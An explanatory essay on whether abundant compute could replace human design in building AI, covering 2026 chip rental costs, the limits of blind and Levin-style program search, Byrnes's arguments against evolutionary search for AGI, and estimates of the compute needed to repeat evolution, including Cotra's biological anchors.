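# Can computing power replace human design in producing AI?

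## What would it mean for compute to replace human design?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have long asked whether abundant computing power would be enough to produce better AI, or whether progress would still need people who understand what they are building. The question matters to them because they can chart the price of computing power over decades and extend the trend, but nobody can do the same for the arrival of good ideas. A forecaster who thinks computation can replace ideas can therefore use that trend to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, while one who doubts it has much less basis for an estimate.

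### Compute, training and models

"Compute" is the amount of computation someone uses or has available. Engineers usually count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.7. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. The totals are huge, so people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^18, which is a one followed by eighteen zeros.

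A phone keyboard that suggests the next word is one use of all this arithmetic. Writing the suggestions by hand (after "thank", offer "you") would be impractical, so programmers instead write a learning algorithm, a procedure that turns data or experience into a trained model. The keyboard's model starts as a long list of random numbers, called parameters. The algorithm takes a snippet of real text, uses the parameters to guess the next word, and compares the guess with the actual next word. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. Training repeats this loop over a great deal of text, and the trained model is the resulting list of numbers. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also predict text, but with far more parameters and data.

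Each guess and each correction takes arithmetic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of one recent training project, uses a rule of thumb of six FLOP per active parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Training a model with a billion active parameters on a hundred billion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^9 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

Computation took over part of the design work long ago, because training sets the numbers in a model. No programmer writes a keyboard's suggestions, for example. People did write the learning algorithm, and the argument is mostly about whether an automated process could find that too. Such a process is called an outer search, and the algorithm it finds is called the inner algorithm. In the standard example, from biology, natural selection was the outer search and the human brain's way of learning from experience is the inner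 algorithm.

### Three claims that often run together

"Compute can replace design" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

The most radical version is that blind search over programs could find an AI that nobody designed. Blind search means trying candidates without understanding why some work, for example by listing programs one after another, drawing them at random, or mutating them and keeping the better ones. *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), by the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, describes a small success in which the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved a program that sorted numbers well, although its code was inscrutable. Even in a case like that, a person has to choose sorting as the problem, decide which instructions the programs may use, and supply lists to sort and a way to score the results.

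Sorting also has a quick and exact test, because a computer only has to check each number against its neighbour. General intelligence has no comparable test. The roboticist Alan Winfield took up this problem in Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014). He called artificial evolution a black-box approach, in which people create the initial conditions and leave the rest to selection. But he also thought those conditions would have to include whole ecosystems of artificial creatures evolving alongside one another, which would require a lot of the human design that the method is meant to avoid. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the total for a blind search is the number of candidates multiplied by the compute needed to evaluate each one.

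A much more modest claim is that people have already designed a good learning algorithm, and it needs only more compute to become very capable. Our World in Data attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to scaling up existing systems, which supports this claim. But scaling, as Our World in Data defines it, means larger datasets and bigger models as well as more compute, so data has to grow too. People also supply the layout of the model and the quantity that training tries to improve (for a language model, how well it predicts the next token), and they decide which abilities are worth measuring afterwards. Under this claim, compute replaces further design but still depends on the design already done.

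The success of scaling large language models is evidence of what compute can do for an algorithm that people had already found, but it doesn't show how long a blind search would have taken to find that algorithm. Jurvetson listed the training of neural networks, which include language models, among engineers' imitations of evolution. Both processes are repetitive, and both produce systems whose insides nobody planned. But a mutation changes a program without regard to whether the change will help, while the training loop calculates, for every parameter at once, which direction would reduce the error. Training therefore relies on mathematics that people worked out and that a blind search doesn't use.

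Finally, compute might be used to run trained AI systems that do the designing, which is called inference compute. If a trained model can propose a change to a learning algorithm, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result, then money spent on chips buys research labour. The work still requires understanding, but the machine supplies it instead of people. The search can cover any code the model can write, a far wider range than the options in a typical automated search. People still choose the research problem, decide what counts as success and set the budget. They also contribute indirectly, because a language model's training text is largely human writing, which can include earlier AI research.

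Someone can accept this last claim and still think blind search is hopeless. The systems available for hire come from learning algorithms that people designed and then scaled up, so the claim depends on scaling having gone far enough and doesn't depend on evolution. Anyone with a big enough computer could in principle run a blind search, whatever the state of AI research, but hiring AI systems as researchers becomes possible only once somebody has built models that are good enough at research.

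### Routes to advanced AI, and why their relative cost matters

Winfield listed three ways to build an AI equal to a human: design it, reverse-engineer it, or evolve it. A current list would add scaling up. Designing an intelligence requires a theory of what intelligence is, but with a good theory it might need little compute. Copying the brain requires detailed measurements of brains and enough compute to run the copy, but less understanding of why the brain works. Evolution, as Winfield noted, avoids the need to understand human intelligence but requires a lot of computation instead. Scaling falls between design and evolution because it needs one good learning algorithm and then a great deal of compute and data.

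Jurvetson saw design and evolution as divergent paths that engineers could not easily combine. Designed systems, he wrote, are predictable and efficient, and engineers can reuse their parts, but they break easily and had so far solved only simple problems. Evolved systems are robust, but they are hard to take apart, and it is hard to move a part from one to another. Two decades later, scaling looks like a partial combination of the two. People design the training procedure but not what the model learns, which is about as hard to read as he expected evolved systems to be.

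Relative cost matters to a forecast because the first route to become affordable determines the date. If a theory of intelligence turned up next year, the price of repeating evolution would hardly matter. But an expensive route can still put a limit on how late the date could be. If repeating evolution would certainly work, and the required compute were known, then advanced AI should arrive no later than the day when somebody can pay for that compute and wants to. If the route is extremely expensive, this limit constrains the forecast very little. Winfield roughly estimated that evolving a human-level AI would take nearly two centuries of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate, and he concluded that the cost was likely to be prohibitive.

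If the price of a FLOP halves every *h* years, a route to AI that now costs *R* times what anyone would pay will become affordable after *h* × log₂*R* years. With *h* set at three years for illustration, a route that is a thousand times too expensive needs about ten halvings, or thirty years, and one that is a million times too expensive needs about sixty years. An error of a factor of a thousand in the estimated compute therefore shifts the forecast by about thirty years. Forecasts made this way depend heavily on the estimate of *R* and on the assumption that prices keep falling.

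Managers in a laboratory face a similar comparison when they choose whether to spend the next million dollars on chips or on researchers' pay. They need to know how many more chips would make up for a shortage of researchers, or the reverse, at current prices and salaries.

### What a dollar of compute buys in 2026

All of these comparisons require a price per FLOP. The H100, an accelerator (a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI) made by Nvidia, is a convenient reference. It dates from 2022 and is no longer the fastest available, but it has a large rental market and several firms publish prices.

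NVIDIA lists a speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the main version of the chip in BF16, a compact number format common in training. This speed requires sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications by zero, and is half as high without it (NVIDIA, 2024). Ordinary training does not use the shortcut, so the relevant peak is about 990 trillion (9.9 × 10^14) FLOP/s.

No training run reaches the chips' theoretical peak, because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and software adds further delays. Utilisation is the useful training arithmetic achieved as a share of that peak. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on clusters of H100s. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a much smaller project to build Romanian-first language models, puts the training of five models at about 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP and 5,682 H100-hours,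 which works out at roughly 45% utilisation.

For a competent run on H100s, 40% of their rated speed is a fair assumption, but some runs achieve less. The Beam project reached 21% in steady running on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. At 18%, a B300 does about as much useful arithmetic as an H100 at 40%, although its rated speed is more than twice as high. The project's engineers did optimisation work to reach 21%, so even how much compute a dollar buys depends partly on human skill.

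Prices are less settled. In mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows $2.82 for an index that combines market prices with surveys of contracts. Three dollars an hour is a reasonable round number. The conversion is then:

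- useful FLOP in an hour: 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18
- useful FLOP for a dollar: 1.4 × 10^18 ÷ 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17

Dividing a quantity of FLOP by 5 × 10^17 gives its approximate cost in 2026 dollars. The billion-parameter model described earlier, at 6 × 10^20 FLOP, would cost about $1,200 to train. A project of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $20 million, and one of 10^30 FLOP about $2 trillion. These sums cover only the rental of chips for the counted arithmetic, not salaries, failed attempts or preliminary experiments.

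At the two prices EconoTimes reports, a dollar buys between 4 × 10^17 and 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP at the same utilisation, and utilisation of 20% would halve either figure. A laboratory that buys newer chips may get more computation per dollar than a renter of old ones. Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggest that Nvidia's GB300 offered roughly twice the performance of the H100 generation per dollar of purchase price in late 2025. An error of a factor of two or three matters very little to this question, because rival estimates differ by many powers of ten.

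The assumption of steadily falling prices looks less secure. SemiAnalysis' index for the H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 in late 2025, and stayed near that level into spring 2026. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the chip's price on the trading platform Ornn then rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026, as buyers who could not get newer chips turned to old ones. A long decline in the cost of computation can evidently pause when demand exceeds supply, and a serious attempt to replace researchers with compute would add to demand.

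Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. He attributed the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. NVIDIA quotes a SemiAnalysis benchmark from April 2026 in which an H100 runs GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for about nine cents per million tokens. At that rate a dollar pays for about eleven million tokens, though whether any of that text amounts to research depends on the model that writes it.

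## Why can't a large enough computer simply try every program?

A program is a finite string of bits, the zeros and ones in which a computer stores everything. Somebody could in principle list every program up to a given length and test each one, and if a good learning algorithm of that length exists, the list contains it. The obstacle is the cost of blind search, as described earlier:

total compute = number of candidates tested × evaluation cost (the compute for testing one)

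Suppose a project has a budget of 10^27 FLOP, about $2 billion at the price worked out above, and each test uses 10^18 FLOP. Each test is small, enough to train a model with 100 million parameters on 1.7 billion tokens, and takes about 45 minutes on one H100. The project can run a billion such tests. If it picks candidates at random, it has about a 63% chance of finding a good enough one when one in a billion qualifies, but only about a 0.1% chance when one in a trillion does.

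Rarity is easier to handle in bits. Picking one item out of 2^n takes n yes-or-no choices, and a billion is about 2^30, so this project can find designs that need about 30 bits of specification. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text. A program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, has about 10^301 rivals of the same length, and testing them all would take 10^319 FLOP. More money barely helps, since doubling the budget adds one bit and multiplying it by a thousand adds ten. A more expensive test makes things worse:

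| Compute per test | Tests for 10^27 FLOP | Bits within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 FLOP (a few thousandths of a second on an H100) | 10^15 | 50 |
| 10^18 FLOP | 10^9 | 30 |
| 6 × 10^20 FLOP (training the billion-parameter model described earlier) | 1.7 million | 21 |
| 10^25 FLOP (a $20 million training project) | 100 | 7 |

Counting every other program as a failure overstates the difficulty, because many programs do the same thing in slightly different ways. The share that would work could therefore be far larger than one in 10^301. Nobody knows that share for learning algorithms, and it depends on the programming language. A neural network takes far fewer bits to write in a language with a built-in instruction for multiplying matrices, but the person who built in that instruction has already supplied some of the design.

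### Levin's universal search

Some programs never stop running, so a computer can't test them one after another. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised a method that avoids this problem. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes how it runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of *l* bits a fraction 2^-*l* of the time, so each extra bit halves a program's share. A simpler variant runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The method checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one.

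If a program of *l* bits would solve the problem in time *T*, including the check, then Levin's search needs at most 2^*l* × *T*, even if nobody knows the program in advance. The factor 2^*l* is the same for easy and hard instances of a problem, so theorists call it a constant, and by their standard the search is as fast as the best program. In practice the constant is far too large. If the program needs one second, the search could take 34 years for a 30-bit program and 4 × 10^22 years for a 100-bit one.

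Hutter found a method that avoids this multiplication. It takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus some overheads. One overhead is a fixed amount of time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and he conceded that his bounds on it are "tremendous". His method also needs a formal definition of the problem. He noted that it doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and intelligence is surely one of those. There is also little hope of making Levin's constant manageable in general. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, pointed out that the slowdown must grow faster than any polynomial in the program's length unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

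Levin is less pessimistic about the constants. In a 2021 talk, he remarked that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in. Levin explains in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that every wasted bit in a language doubles the search time, so the brain would need an inner language in which good ideas are short. He suspects that it has one, but admits that this is only a feeling. Even if he is right, this would be little help to anyone planning a blind search, because such a language would itself be a very good design that somebody has to find first.

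Achille and Soatto (2025) prove in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that, for tasks with a reliable way to check answers, the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up from past data equals the information the data share with the solution. Each relevant bit that the searcher already has can therefore halve the work. If knowledge settles 970 bits of a 1,000-bit program, the searcher can find the remaining 30 with about a billion tests. Without that knowledge, the search would need 2^970 times as much compute. Schmidhuber demonstrated the effect on a small scale with his *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a version of Levin's search that reuses earlier solutions. In his experiments, the reuse made the search a thousand times faster, which corresponds to about ten bits.

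Achille and Soatto also show that a solver with unlimited time can succeed by brute force without learning anything. So compute can completely replace understanding in the limit, but each doubling of compute replaces only one bit of knowledge.

### No free lunch

Without knowledge of the problem, no general-purpose search does better on average than enumeration. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two search methods perform equally well, averaged over all possible problems, when they test the same number of distinct candidates. A "problem" here is any assignment of scores to candidates. For example, if three candidates each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments. If all eight are equally likely, the scores of two candidates give no clue to the score of the third. A method that moves towards higher scores therefore does no better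 on average than one that moves towards lower scores or guesses randomly.

This result does not rule out general learning algorithms, although people have often cited its counterpart in machine learning as a reason to design a special method for every task. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that nearly all the problems in the average are patternless noise, since at most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets compress well because they contain patterns. The paper also reports that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were built for. Networks designed for vision made useful predictions from tables of data on airline delays and online clicks that had been rearranged into images, although the tables had no spatial structure. A single learner that favours simple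 patterns can therefore serve many real tasks.

So the theorems rule out a search that beats random guessing without assuming anything, but they don't rule out a general learning algorithm or an automated search that finds one. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready concluded from their result that a searcher needs knowledge specific to the problem. But that knowledge can be quite weak, for instance that small changes to a candidate usually cause small changes in its score.

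### Partial credit

Evolution and training can avoid trying every program because they build on partial progress. Suppose a lock has 1,000 switches. If a thief can only see whether the lock opens, he may have to try all 2^1000 settings. If a dial also shows how many switches are in the right position, he can flip one at a time, keep each flip that raises the count, and open the lock after trying each switch at most once. Biologists call this cumulative selection, because each round starts from the improvements of the last. Natural selection is much less tidy, since most mutations do nothing useful, but it also benefits from partial credit.

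Gradients, the directions of improvement that the training loop calculates, provide far more information from each test. For a billion parameters, calculating them takes only about twice as much computation as making the prediction, whereas nudging the parameters one at a time would take a billion evaluations. Training can therefore set billions of numbers even though there are far too many possible settings to try.

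Both shortcuts need near misses to score better than complete failures, and gradients also need a score that changes smoothly. The code of a learning algorithm often meets neither condition. Changing one symbol in a training program will probably make it crash or learn nothing, and a program that crashes gets the same score whether it was one symbol from a breakthrough or complete nonsense. Partial credit can reduce the number of candidates a search must try, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to evaluate each one.

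### When automated design pays

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argued against expecting a search to design an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person. The computation needed to evaluate each candidate program is central to his argument. He was responding to people who think AGI will come about as the human brain did. They expect an outer search to do most of the design work and to find an inner algorithm that people don't understand and that is intelligent by itself once the search has stopped. His argument doesn't apply to automated tuning of a few settings in a human-written algorithm, which he expected plenty of.

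He first argued from precedent. Engineers who wanted to fly studied wings and airflow instead of breeding generations of flying machines. Likewise, he wrote, people had invented every learning algorithm his readers had heard of.

People use automated search to produce image classifiers, but Byrnes argued that it is less suited to producing learning algorithms, because automated design is best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are "horrifically complicated". An image classifier runs thousands of times a second, so training can test it repeatedly, and it has to capture more detail about what trucks and fish look like than anyone could write down. A single run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles behind it are simple enough for people to find, such as following the gradient, expecting to see again what has been seen before, and assuming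 that things are made of other things.

Byrnes also argued that a search modeled on evolution has to let each candidate algorithm learn about the world from scratch before judging it. People take years to do this, so he guessed that an early AGI algorithm would need at least weeks or months per run, and quite possibly more than a year. With so few runs, the outer search would receive only "dozens of bits" of information, enough to adjust settings but far too little to invent an unfamiliar learning algorithm. Rather than wait for the search, programmers would do ordinary engineering, looking at each result, forming a theory of what went wrong and trying a fix.

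Byrnes's estimate of "dozens" is about right for runs done one after another. A ten-year project with month-long runs gets 120 of them, and comparing each new version with the old yields at most one bit. With more money, the project could run a thousand versions at once and keep the best, which would yield up to ten bits a month, or 1,200 bits in ten years. If each run used a thousand H100s, that would take about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP and cost about $240 billion. The limit therefore depends on the budget more than Byrnes allowed. Small, quick tests would be a cheaper way to get more bits, but they might favor algorithms that work only at small scale.

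A searcher could also save time by passing knowledge from one version of the algorithm to the next. Byrnes thinks a human would then have to design a store of knowledge that stays usable when the rest of the algorithm changes. One reader asked why evolution couldn't copy pieces of a learned brain into the offspring. Byrnes replied that if knowledge and learning machinery are mixed, it is hard to tell which parts to copy and which to alter.

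The remaining possibility is that one search produces both a large stock of knowledge and the ability to keep adding to it. He called this probably the weakest part of his argument, but gave two reasons to doubt it would work. First, if the search rewards algorithms for reading a biology textbook and answering questions on it, an algorithm that already knows biology will do better, so the reward favours prior knowledge over learning. Second, the outer search would itself have to be good at building up knowledge to produce a knowledgeable algorithm, so the project would be solving the central problem of AGI twice, by two different methods.

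Finally, Byrnes expected an algorithm that nobody understands to run slower than a human-designed equivalent, possibly by orders of magnitude. This slowdown would come on top of the computation needed to find the algorithm. A programmer who knows that an algorithm needs to sort a list can use a fast sorting routine suited to the chip. If nobody knows that the algorithm sorts anything, the search has to build sorting out of the operations available in the network, which are mostly matrix multiplications. The same goes for storing and retrieving data.

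### Evolved learning rules, hidden inefficiency and learning from a prompt

One commenter thought the post came close to attacking a straw man because it ignored work on evolving learning rules, including a project called AutoML-Zero. The commenter's best example was a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a well-known method for learning from rewards. This seemed to be exactly what Byrnes said had never happened.

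Byrnes replied that the search had chosen only one part of the algorithm, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. By his calculation, this formula contained at most 104 bits of information, and it would sit inside thousands of lines of code written by people. The researchers had also deliberately made their search language expressive enough to cover existing methods. Byrnes is right that people did most of the designing. But 104 bits still allow about 2 × 10^31 formulas, far too many to try one by one, so selection helped the search succeed where trying every formula would have failed. Byrnes accepted that such searches are valuable, and even that a few more of them might lead to AGI, though he doubted it.

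Another commenter objected more directly to Byrnes's efficiency argument, writing that a designer can choose a network whose operations suit the fastest available chips, and training will learn to use those operations well. They expected that a fixed circuit could run practically any algorithm people care about with much less than a tenfold slowdown. Byrnes replied that he thought an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, would be hopelessly slow if it had to invent tree search (looking ahead through branching sequences of moves) out of its own operations. He added that if the remedy was a better kind of network, people would be designing better learning algorithms, as he had predicted. Neither of them had measurements. Since then, the penalty has become easier to avoid because language models can call ordinary software. To sort a long list, for example, a model can write a line of code that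 calls a standard routine. Some hidden inefficiency surely remains inside trained networks, but putting it at "orders of magnitude" is a guess.

Language models were the critics' best counterexample to the claim that people had invented all learning algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could read a few examples of a new task in its prompt and then do the task with no change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Nobody wrote the procedure it used; training on next-word prediction produced it. Byrnes had described a learning algorithm as something that can read a book and then understand the subject better, and one commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could do this with a thousand-word article. The claim therefore seemed to be true only of the learning algorithms that people understood.

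Byrnes conceded that GPT-3 "sorta" learns in this way, but thought it was the wrong kind of learning for AGI. A model holds what it learns from a prompt only in temporary values that it computes while reading, and he doubted that these could support many layers of new ideas built on one another. He argued that people can't learn linear algebra in working memory alone because they need lasting changes in the brain. A commenter suggested giving the model an external memory to write in. Byrnes feared that accumulating notes would bog the model down, because notes lack the structure that lets a bicycle mechanic recall the right fact at the right moment. The two agreed that much of their dispute was about whether an AGI could manage without changing its own parameters after training.

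The counterexample disproves the claim that people invented every learning algorithm. It also weakens the worry that a search would reward prior knowledge over learning. Any long document contains names and facts that no earlier text could have supplied, so a model that learns from the first half will predict the second half better. But the counterexample fits the rule about when automated design is worthwhile fairly well, because learning from a prompt takes seconds, every predicted word gives partial credit, and the skill is too intricate for anyone to write by hand. Byrnes was wrong to assume that all learning algorithms take a lot of computation to run. Training produced one that takes little, as his own rule would suggest, using a network and a training method that people had designed.

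It is still unclear how far this kind of learning can go. GPT-3 could take in about two thousand tokens at a time, while some current models accept a million and keep notes in files, much as the commenter proposed. Developers still retrain their models to make lasting improvements. Even the commenter who argued from the GPT-3 example thought that progress in automatically discovering learning algorithms had been slow enough to raise a rough estimate for the fully automated route from 10^28 operations to 10^33. At 2026 prices, that raises the cost from $20 billion to $2 quadrillion, though the commenter called the revision modest.

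## How much computation would it take to repeat evolution?

Natural selection produced human intelligence from worm-like animals by trial and error, without any understanding of brains. The same amount of trial and error on computers ought to be enough too, so the computation it required would be an upper limit on the computation needed to develop advanced AI.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two arguments based on the evolution of intelligence. The first is that a problem solved by a blind process can't be terribly hard, so clever engineers should be able to solve it too, using any method. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way from birds, bats and insects, which showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. The second is that engineers could run an evolutionary search with as much selection as occurred in nature and expect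 similar results. Planning such a search requires an estimate of how much computation it would take.

### Counting neurons

An estimate requires deciding which parts of natural history to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom started with nervous systems. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, although much of natural selection may have gone into developing it. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals because an evolutionary search has to score every candidate, which for a brain plausibly means simulating how it develops, learns and behaves.

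About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each has 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. The insect total is then 10^24 neurons, which they raised to 10^25 to include other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming they had fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether. The simulation would cover a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.

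The largest uncertainty is the computation needed for each neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. More detailed models could need ten thousand times as much again. Models that treat whole groups of neurons together might need a thousand times less than the simple one. Multiplying 10^25 neurons by the time and by each of these speeds gives the following totals:

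| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 |
| Most detailed | 1.2 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to repeat evolution in one year. The upper figure matches the most detailed models. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because their inputs give about 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would multiply computing power by 10^15, which is just enough to reach the published lower figure but a thousand times too little to reach the corrected one.

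### The evolution anchor

The best-known version of the estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which asked her in 2020 to forecast when human-level AI would arrive (Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*). *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimate is based on six biological quantities, called anchors. Three of them involve a network about as powerful as a human brain and differ in its "horizon", roughly how much experience the model needs before its performance can be judged. The costs below use the 5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar worked out earlier.

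| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | $20 billion |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 30 seconds | 10^31 | $20 trillion |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | $6 quadrillion |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | $60 quadrillion |
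| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | $2 × 10^20 |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | $2 × 10^23 |

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the main steps in Cotra's derivation of the evolution anchor. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. At 10^4 FLOP/s each, their brains performed 10^25 FLOP every second. Over a billion years, rounded down to 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP. Without the rounding it would be about three times higher, which makes no practical difference. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would nearly match the worms' combined speed, but humans did not exist for most of that time.

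The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms would have about 3 × 10^23 neurons at 33 FLOP/s each. She therefore counted about a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom, but gave each one more computation than their least computation-intensive model does. These differences, which may be errors, nearly cancel, so her total is close to the bottom of their corrected range.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and reserved another 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe the evolution anchor as a soft upper bound. This description depends on human-designed algorithms being at least as efficient as natural selection. Cotra expected progress in algorithms to lower the evolution figure to about 10^36 FLOP by 2100.

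### The bill

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so $2 × 10^23 is nearly two billion years of world output. A hypothetical fleet of 100 million H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. It would take about 80 billion years to reach 10^41 FLOP, several times the age of the universe.

Falling prices would help slowly. If the price of a FLOP halved every three years, as in the earlier illustration, a buyer with $1 trillion would wait about 113 years. Long before then, chip designers might run into a physical limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The forecaster Ege Erdil, whose work Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, assumed that one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. At that rate, even a computer that used only the minimum energy per erasure would need as much energy for 10^41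 FLOP as humanity now uses in 50 to 500 years. Only a reversible computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in theory use less.

Erdil had used Landauer's principle to estimate an upper limit on how much computation evolution itself could have done. He started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and calculated how many bits it could erase in a year. He then divided the result by about 10^11, because living things are far from the physical limit and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. Over a billion years, this left 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that using Landauer's limit overstated how much computation living things could do. When they instead converted energy to FLOP at the efficiency of the human body, they got 2 × 10^40 FLOP, and the efficiency of the brain gave 6 × 10^40.

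Those figures are surprisingly close to Cotra's, given how differently they were reached. But the methods aren't fully independent, because both use an estimate of how much arithmetic a brain does. Also, a limit on how much information living things processed doesn't limit how much computation it would take to simulate them. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledged that simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself.

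### Skipping the waste

Engineers repeating evolution could avoid its inefficiencies. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence, because the extra food and slower growth it requires often outweigh its benefits to an animal. In a very dangerous habitat, animals die before they can benefit from learning. Much of the selection was for traits such as immunity, as animals and parasites kept evolving in response to each other. Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and can get stuck on designs that an engineer would abandon. An engineer could instead select for intelligence with a series of increasingly difficult tests. Cotra similarly argued that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, so there is no reason to expect them to minimize the computation needed to find intelligence.

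Shulman and Bostrom did not know how much computation all this would save, but thought it might be a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25. Using Cotra's figure, a factor of 10^5 would bring the cost down to $2 quintillion, and a factor of 10^10 would bring it down to $20 trillion, or about two months of world output.

Saving 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10^16 FLOP, about 25 seconds of work for a single H100, which nobody believes is enough to evolve a mind. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic in Ahuja and Schmidt's survey, thought evolutionary algorithms were so inefficient that he would cut the anchor's weight to 3%.

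Most of these savings come from human design. People have to write the graded tests, recognise dead ends and work out which mutations aren't worth trying. If a search needs ten billion times less computation than nature's because engineers improved it in these ways, it is evidence that understanding matters as well as computing power.

### Simulating a world

Cotra's total counts only the computation for brains. A simulated animal also needs food to find and predators to avoid, and Sempere objected that the total leaves out the computation needed to simulate them.

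Simulating the environment could take a trivial or overwhelming amount of computation, depending on the detail required. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that the hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft, running for a billion years, would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible beside the 10^41 FLOP for the brains, but they cover only one copy of the world, and a single game of Minecraft can't hold 10^21 worms. If each worm had a separate environment that took 10^11 FLOP/s to simulate, about what a modest graphics card provides, the environments would take 10^48 FLOP in total, and the brains would add very little to that.

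*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose, argued that Cotra's upper bound may be far too low. Its argument was that evolution changes DNA, so a true upper bound has to include the computation needed to simulate molecules. The post assumed one FLOP per atom per second for 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, and multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment. Over a billion years, that comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought one FLOP per atom was much too low, because atoms interact, and they found the factor of a million arbitrary.

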